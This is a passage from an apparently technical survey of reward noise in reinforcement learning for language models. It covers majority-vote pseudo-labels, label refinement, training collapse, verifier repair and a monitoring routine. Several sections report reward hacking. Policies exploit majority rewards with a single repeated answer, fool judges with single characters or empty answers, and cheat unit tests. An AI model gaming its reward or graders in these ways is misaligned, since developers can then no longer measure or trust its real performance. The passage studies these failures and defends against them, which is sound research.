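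Scattered answers don't weaken this push much either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The two accepted rollouts have a combined advantage of +3.46, compared with +3.87 if five rollouts had agreed on 24.

A more likely explanation is that training on the correctly labeled questions also improves the policy's answers to the others, so the labels improve too. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. That is possible only if the majority answer changed from wrong to right on many questions.

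### When a vote beats a label

Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. With ties broken at random, the majority answer from eight rollouts is right about 71% of the time, and the majority answer from 64 rollouts is right about 95% of the time. If the policy instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority answer from 64 rollouts is the wrong label about 95% of the time.

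*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in the majority answer. The policy's most likely answer may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favor a less likely one. More rollouts reduce only the second error.

The right answer only has to be the most common one, so 20% of the votes may be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. Majority labels are therefore most useful on questions the policy already solves fairly often. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

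### Online Label Refinement

Online Label Refinement, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, keeps the answer key but overrules it on some questions. It relies on the early gains in accuracy on mislabeled questions. The method works as follows:

1. For the first five epochs (passes through the data), train on the labels in the key. In every epoch, record each question's majority answer and the share of rollouts that gave it.
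2. After that, fit a straight line to all the shares recorded for the question. The slope of the line is the average change in the share per epoch.
3. Check whether the current majority answer is also the one that has won the vote most often so far.
4. If it is, and the slope is above 0.05, reward the rollouts that match the majority answer. Otherwise, use the label in the key.

For example, suppose 42 is the most common answer to a question in each of the first six epochs, appearing in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the eight rollouts. The slope of its share of the rollouts is about 0.079 per epoch, so 42 replaces the label. The algorithm repeats the test in every epoch, so the original label can return.

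Under the slope rule, if all eight rollouts agree from the start, the slope is zero and the question keeps its label, even if the label is wrong. The threshold also becomes harder to reach as the history grows. For example, a share that climbs steadily from 25% to 100% over 16 epochs has a slope of exactly 0.05.

A rising share is better evidence than a high one. If the policy never gives the answer in the key during the first five epochs, the question produces no rewards, and the share of 42 can rise only because of what the policy learns from other questions, most of which may have correct labels. If the policy does give the wrong answer in the key, that answer earns rewards and may win the vote, but replacing the label with it changes nothing.

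Replacing the label is risky when a wrong answer that differs from the key becomes more common because of training on other questions, which a shared misconception could cause. Once that answer becomes the label, the policy is rewarded for giving it, and the answer's share rises further. The slope of that share is then no longer independent evidence.

### What the theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the early part of training. It tracks the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of the wrong answer in the key. For a mislabeled question, the average change in this quantity is proportional to:

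drift = γ × (1 − ρ) × G_c − ρ × G_n

Here ρ is the share of wrong labels, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for the critical share. The first term is how much correctly labeled questions help, and the second is how much wrong labels hurt. Setting the drift to zero gives the critical share.

The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts with a lead over the listed one, that training steps are small, and that each question gets enough rollouts. It also assumes that γ is positive, which means that making correct answers more likely on clean questions also makes them more likely on mislabeled ones on average, though not necessarily on every one. Yang and colleagues support these assumptions by showing that correct answers became more common on mislabeled questions, but the theorem is meant to explain that result, and it doesn't measure γ.

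A second theorem shows that if the replacements correct a share Δ of the wrong labels, the critical share of wrong labels that training can tolerate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − Δ). With a critical share of one third, correcting 40% of the wrong labels would raise the limit to about 56%. The proof also shows that the chance of a wrong replacement falls exponentially with the number of rollouts, but it assumes that the correct answer is already the policy's most likely one. It therefore covers sampling error but not cases where most rollouts make the same mistake.

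### Results on 800 problems

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the same 800 problems and the same model (Qwen3-4B-Base) as in their experiments with active and inactive labels, using eight rollouts per problem. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the gain over plain GRPO.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive labels, refined | Gain in points | Active labels, refined | Gain in points |
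|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.9% | +0.4 | 44.0% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 44.4% | +5.7 | 38.7% | +1.7 |
| 50% | 44.9% | +8.8 | 41.9% | +6.4 |
| 70% | 38.9% | +2.1 | 37.2% | +2.2 |
| 90% | 37.4% | +1.2 | 25.1% | +3.4 |

The average gain is 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gains are 3.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. The largest gain is at 50% inactive labels, where accuracy rises from 36.1% to 44.9%.

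When half the labels were wrong and active, the majority answer was correct on more than 90% of the questions whose labels the method replaced. Removing either test lowered average accuracy, from 41.9% to 37.0% without the slope test and to 37.2% without the consistency test.

Combining the labels with the majority vote also beat using either alone. Test-time reinforcement learning on the same problems, without labels, reached 36.9%. Plain GRPO with half the labels wrong did slightly worse than this label-free training.

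However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the settings. With active labels, a slope threshold of 0.05 gave 41.9%, but the five other thresholds gave between 35.4% and 37.4%. Warm-up periods of 2, 6 and 8 epochs gave 36.3% to 37.1%. At a threshold of 0.2, the method should replace few labels, yet it still scored 1.1 points above plain GRPO. This suggests that differences of a point or so mean little. A developer whose only labels are noisy would also have no reliable way to find the best threshold.

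The gains were much smaller on larger models. With half the labels wrong, they were 0.3 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 0.7 and 1.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The gains persisted with more data. With 4,000 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.6 points with inactive labels and 3.6 with active ones.

### Why unused labels cost so much

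An inactive label should only waste a question, and replacing it should only recover that question. The losses in this experiment are too large to be explained by wasted questions alone. With 10% of the labels inactive, the policy had 720 usable questions and scored 44.5%. With 4,000 questions and half the labels inactive, it had 2,000 usable questions but scored only 40.5%.

The KL penalty may explain part of the loss. When all rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model. If this happens on half the questions, the rewards become weaker relative to the penalty. The penalty in these runs was small, though, so this effect may also be small.

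Some inactive labels may also have matched a rollout occasionally, although Yang and colleagues chose strings that the model was unlikely to produce. A single chance match in a group of eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65.

Another possible explanation is that some runs improved suddenly, perhaps by learning to reason at greater length, while others did not. Apart from a few runs that failed badly, most runs on 800 problems ended either between 35% and 40% or close to 44%, with very few in between. If each wasted question lowered accuracy a little, the scores should decline more smoothly. Differences on the two small AIME tests account for nearly half of the drop between 10% and 50% inactive labels.

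If this is right, the gain of 8.8 points partly reflects whether a run made the jump, and repeating each run several times would show how often that happens. Without a result for entirely correct labels, we also can't tell how much accuracy the method could have recovered. The larger Qwen model's results fit the simple account better. With half the labels wrong, it scored 46.8% with inactive labels and 40.5% with active ones, and refinement added little in the inactive case.

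### When the model is confidently wrong

Without a key, nothing outside the policy can overrule a mistake that most rollouts share. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyze what the majority reward does to a single question. If training with a KL penalty of strength β ran to completion on one vote, the odds of the majority answer would change as follows:

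odds after training = e^(1/β) × odds before training

The factor is always greater than 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the same answer remains the majority, its probability approaches 1. In a test with 1,024 rollouts per step on a single problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps.

As the rollouts converge on a wrong answer, the lucky hits disappear. In the earlier example, five of the eight rewards were right. If all eight rollouts gave 24, every reward would be wrong, even though the label would be the same and the measured reward would be perfect.

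The theorem requires the majority answer to stay the same, which is realistic when a model trains on one question alone but not when it trains on many together. If the majority answers had stayed the same, test-time reinforcement learning could not have beaten the initial vote by 20 points. He et al. also found that training on one problem can change a model's answers to others. They trained a model on six problems separately, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. The highest-reward response was usually wrong on each of the six, yet the training led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

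Transfer didn't prevent failure on a large dataset. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority rewards on about 17,000 problems. At first, the model matched or beat one trained with correct labels. Then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards dropped from roughly 80% to 48% over about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

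This may be partly because a majority reward can be exploited. A policy that gave the same answer to every question would always match the majority and earn the full reward. That answer would be a trigger that works on every question, like the word "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments.

Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

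Training on small datasets of 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, but with 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. The policy trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to its starting point, with about half the KL divergence of the one trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes answers to a few questions without changing how it reasons elsewhere. This would help explain why test-time reinforcement learning works on benchmarks with a few dozen questions.

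In an extreme case, the model's majority answer was wrong on nearly all of the 32 training problems, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. The model can't have learned which answers were right from these labels. As with random rewards, it may have learned the answer format or made more use of an existing skill.

He and colleagues propose using the time until collapse to choose a base model for ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with correct labels, and the test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires correct answers. A developer without labels would therefore need another sign of collapse.

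### Losses hidden by the average

Overall accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) follows each problem through the training of three models. Across the models, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first and then lost accuracy, 44.5% were solvable from the start and remained so, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

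On MATH-500, the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet Llama's pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Both Llama results can be true only if the model gained more accuracy on the other problems than it lost on the 53.8%. Since just 0.2% were newly learned, most of the gain must have come from problems the model could already solve some of the time. The model must therefore have lost only part of its accuracy on many of the 53.8%, so Lin and colleagues overstate the damage when they call all of them "corrupted from correct to incorrect".

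They also report that, among the Llama model's MATH-500 problems that got worse or ended up wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Some decline is inevitable because these problems were chosen for ending badly, but the timing is informative. The majority answer changed often at first, then settled, and accuracy visibly fell only after that. The share of correct samples was 41.1% while the majority answer was still changing often and 3.3% once it had settled.

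The flip rate, or how often the majority answer changes between steps, can give a warning without any labels. It can't show whether the policy has settled on a right or a wrong answer, because the flips stop in both cases. Any answer, right or wrong, that wins consistently and gains votes also passes both tests in Online Label Refinement. Those tests are more trustworthy when the rewards come from the answer key rather than the majority vote.

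Lin and colleagues use the flip rate in the TTRL-Guard method. It reduces rewards while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips questions that were once contested but have since settled. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method slows the policy's move toward a single answer, but it cannot determine which answer is correct.

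### A little outside checking

An outside check can reject a popular wrong answer, and checking only the majority answer takes one check per question instead of one per rollout. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, a method that uses a program to prove the majority answer in Lean before rewarding it. For one model, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 35.40% with the proof check and 35.56% with correct labels. Two other models also did as well with the proof check as with correct labels.

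In these runs, the policy did about as well with an imperfect check as it did with correct labels. The system has to translate each answer into a formal statement before checking it, and the translation can be wrong. Of the answers the system accepts, 84.5% are correct.

A check that is often wrong can still improve a majority vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes. To break the cycle, the method checks rollouts with an external tool and gives those that pass more weight in the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the rollouts that the tool approved were correct, but the weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the rollouts that failed the check made results worse. A weighted vote can tolerate the tool's mistakes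 because a correct answer that fails the check still has some weight.

Another option is to pay for correct labels on some problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang et al., 2026), in which correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

The choice of which questions to label can affect how many errors are fixed. In the tool-checking study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions. At that rate, about 260 of 1,000 training questions would have wrong majority labels. Buying correct labels for 200 questions chosen at random would fix about 52 errors, and the other 148 labels would only confirm the majority answer. A method that perfectly identified questions with wrong majority labels would fix 200. Random selection would fix more errors on harder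 material, since the majority was wrong on 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

The hard part is finding the doubtful questions. A split vote is easy to notice, but when nearly every rollout makes the same mistake, the vote looks the same as it does on a question the model has mastered. Exposing that mistake requires outside evidence, such as a proof, a program that tests the answer, or a person who solves the problem independently.

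## Repairing verifiers and datasets

A developer can also use outside evidence to fix the verifier or the answer key, so that fewer rewards are wrong. Every repair requires computation or labor, and many reduce one kind of error but risk adding the other.

### Rechecking what the rules reject

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, built a repair for Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker for mathematics. They first audited its mistakes by having a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, answer each of about 250,000 problems four times. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required box, and two larger language models compared these with the reference answers. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The researchers read 200 of those and found one that the models had misjudged.

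The audit also suggests a false-negative rate of at least roughly 10%, close to the 10.4% that another rule-based checker showed on MATH-500. The model wrote about a million answers, of which the checker accepted at most about 780,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer. For example, the checker rejected "odd" when the reference was "Any odd number of participants".

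The repair, also called TinyV, works as follows:

1. The researchers collected 638,000 labeled examples from the audit and from correct answers that a language model had rewritten in unusual forms.
2. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 of these, half of them correct. It reads the question, the reference and the policy's answer, then outputs "True" or "False".
3. During training, Prime Verifier grades every rollout, and its acceptances are final.
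4. TinyV rechecks only the rejections. If it outputs "True", the rollout earns the reward after all.

This adds 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict did about as well, but training took 54 hours instead of 19. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' combined verifier, which also rechecks rejections, gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

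| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because Prime Verifier misgrades answers to them. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points.

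The training problems also favored TinyV, since the researchers picked 5,000 where Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers. But they graded the last three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have rejected some correct answers written in unusual forms.

### Why a recheck can only add false positives

TinyV never sees an accepted rollout, so it can't take a reward away. Each time it overrules the checker, it either repairs a false negative or creates a false positive. Suppose the rules have a false-positive rate f and a false-negative rate n. The recheck overturns a share a of the wrongly rejected correct answers and a share b of the rightly rejected wrong ones. The combined rates are:

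new false-negative rate = n × (1 − a)

new false-positive rate = f + (1 − f) × b

J therefore rises only if n × a exceeds (1 − f) × b. If the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones, and the recheck accepts 80% of the correct answers they rejected, b must be below 8% for J to rise.

A recheck that raises J may still not help on hard questions. Suppose b is 5% and the policy solves 20% of problems. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the recheck newly accepts 16 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. J rises from 0.90 to 0.93, but in groups of eight, the advantage gap between correct and wrong answers falls from about 1.93 to 1.90 because the extra false positives reduce the advantages of the rare correct answers. If the policy solves 80% of problems, the same recheck widens the gap from 1.79 to 1.95.

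These figures assume random errors. If the 40 wrong answers share a feature that the policy can copy, the damage can be far greater, as it was when Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier accepted single characters. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false-positive rate, so it is unclear how close their set-up comes to either problem.

Rechecking rejected answers also does not correct a wrong answer key, because the recheck uses the same key and skips the rollouts that match it.

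If a verifier accepts too many wrong answers, as a small set of unit tests may, a developer can recheck only the answers it accepts. This can remove false positives, but it can't remove false negatives and may add some.

### A better classifier that barely improved training

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced rule-based verifiers with a fine-tuned language model that reads the whole response, finds the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. They trained the model on about 43,000 labeled responses to mathematics, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions.

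On a separate set of 6,468 responses, the 7-billion-parameter version gave the right verdict 96.4% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Math-Verify. Much of that gap comes from question types that Math-Verify was not designed for. On mathematics alone, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 94.9% of the time and Math-Verify 87.7%.

The researchers then used each verifier to train two policies with GRPO, and people graded the results on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 54.6% to 72.2% with Math-Verify and to 73.0% with xVerify. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 57.2% to 60.4% with Math-Verify and to 61.2% with xVerify. Although xVerify is far more accurate, the policies trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher in each case, but they improved sooner.

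One reason is that a policy can learn to avoid many false negatives. Policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box it checks. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it does little harm, since the boxed answer still has to be right.

Math-Verify missed nearly all the correct multiple-choice answers in the fixed set, but training with it still raised Qwen's score on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark, from 76.8% to 88.0%. Qwen trained with xVerify scored only 0.4 points higher. Some of the gain with Math-Verify may have come from training on other kinds of question.

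### What a fixed test set misses

A fixed set of responses gives full weight to every false negative that the policy can learn to avoid, even if the policy will stop triggering it within a few dozen steps. It can also miss the most important false positives, such as single characters or empty answers, because no model had been rewarded for writing them when the developers collected the responses.

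Like J, a single accuracy figure also hides which kind of error dominates and whether the errors fall on the same questions.

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad verifiers, but less useful for ranking good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In another study they describe, a judge that worked through a checklist trained better policies than specialized reward models that had beaten it on a standard benchmark.

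Measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs avoids some of these problems. Plesner and colleagues did this throughout training by running the unit tests alongside their language model judges. They caution that the resulting accuracies can't be used to compare the judges directly, because each judge graded a different policy's outputs.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a policy could still find ways to fool them.

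### Correcting or dropping faulty problems

When the reference answer itself is wrong, the developer has to repair the data, either by correcting the answer or by dropping the problem. Correcting the answer, as Zhu and Kang did with GPT-5 Pro and human reviewers, keeps the problem but requires finding the right answer. Dropping the problem takes less work because it requires only good evidence of an error, such as two strong models that agree with each other and disagree with the reference. But it can also remove valid problems on which both models make the same mistake, which are likely to be hard ones. Where errors are common, dropping also wastes a lot of data, and it would have removed 62% of the database examples that Zhu and Kang reviewed.

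Faults in unit tests are often concentrated in a few tasks, so repairing them takes less work. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang found that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. Repair may still improve training only slightly, since the faulty tests in that study had no detectable effect on accuracy on new tasks.

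New tests need checking too, because most of the tests a language model wrote in Rajan's audit rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated loop that ran candidate repairs in an isolated environment fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. They also cite a study of tool-using agents in which stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Neither result shows how much a policy would gain from training on the repaired tasks.

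Faults can also enter through the worked examples that a model learns from before reinforcement learning. In one study in the survey, 1.2% of those examples contained solutions that cheated the tests. Two of six models trained on them started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the examples that failed a trustworthy check prevented this.

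### What difficulty filters remove

Many training recipes discard problems that the model always or never solves. DAPO does this at every step, and others do it once before training. A problem can look unsolved because it is too hard, its reference answer is wrong, or the verifier cannot parse correct answers to it.

Misread answers can account for a large share of the problems that seem unsolved. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no rollouts on 50% of problems, while language model graders found no correct rollouts on only 35%. About three in ten of the seemingly unsolved problems therefore had at least one correct answer, and DAPO's filter would have discarded them.

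Selecting hard problems can make the verifier's errors more common. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 problems has 150 hard ones and 50 easy ones that look hard because the verifier can't parse their correct answers. If a developer keeps only problems with a measured success rate below 20%, these 200 remain, and the share with unparseable answers rises from 5% to 25%. This may have happened in the study by Xu and colleagues. On the hard problems they chose for training, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts, compared with about 9% of answers in their audit of the full dataset, though different models wrote the rollouts and the audited answers.

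Filtering out problems with a success rate of zero removes the misread problems and most inactive wrong labels, but also the hardest valid problems. Active wrong labels remain because the policy's answers sometimes match them, which counts as a success.

More attempts help separate hard problems from faulty ones. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of cases, but all 64 in only 4%. If the answers are scattered, the problem is probably too hard. If most rollouts agree on an answer that the verifier rejects, the key may be wrong, the checker may have misread the answer, or the rollouts may share a mistake. A recheck can find misread answers, but telling a wrong key from a shared mistake requires outside evidence.

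Another kind of filter keeps only problems with easily checked answers. Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 such problems from a dataset called DeepScaleR. These models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% and 62.7% when trained on hard-to-check problems with the faulty rules. On the other three benchmarks, one model did worse and the other slightly better. The datasets also differ in content, but the result suggests that training on a type of question with noisy rewards can be better than not training on it at all.

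### A procedure for a training run

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward. The steps below turn that advice into a routine. The sample sizes come from standard formulas for sampling error. No study has tested the routine as a whole.

1. **Measure both error rates before training.** Let the policy write 1,000 rollouts, each for a different problem, and run the verifier on them. Then have people, or a stronger and independent checker, label 200 accepted and 200 rejected rollouts. Suppose the verifier accepted 250, and the labels show that 10% of the accepted sample is wrong and 8% of the rejected sample is correct. Scaled up, that is 25 false positives among 715 wrong answers and 60 false negatives among 285 correct ones. The rates are 3.5%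 and 21%, and J is about 0.75. With only 200 labeled rejections, the false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

2. **Read the errors before deciding what to fix.** If the false positives share a phrase, a format or an empty answer, repair the verifier before training, however rare they are. If the false negatives share a format, ask the policy for a different one or fix the rule. Add a recheck only if a labeled sample shows that it rescues enough correct answers to make up for the wrong ones it accepts.

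3. **Inspect the unsolved problems.** Start with those on which most rollouts agree. Correct the reference if the right answer is clear, and drop the problem if it isn't.

4. **Track a trusted sample.** Set aside 400 problems with carefully checked references and the same mix of answer types as the training data. Every 50 steps, sample one rollout for each and grade it with both the training verifier and the trusted method. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which a policy had locked into empty answers within about 170 steps, so a check every few hundred steps could come too late.

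5. **Watch the gap between the two scores.** The share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, minus the share that are really correct, equals:

   gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

If the verifier consistently accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the gap between training reward and trusted accuracy falls from +2 points at 20% accuracy to −7 points at 80%. So if the gap rises while the policy improves, the error rates have changed. If the two graders disagree on about 7% of rollouts, a 5-point rise in the gap between two checks is unlikely to be chance. A training reward that keeps rising while trusted accuracy falls is a reason to stop training and read the responses.

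6. **Repeat the first measurement on the final policy.** Choose the checkpoint with the highest trusted accuracy, and report its score on a second trusted sample, because picking the best of many checkpoints inflates the score on the first.
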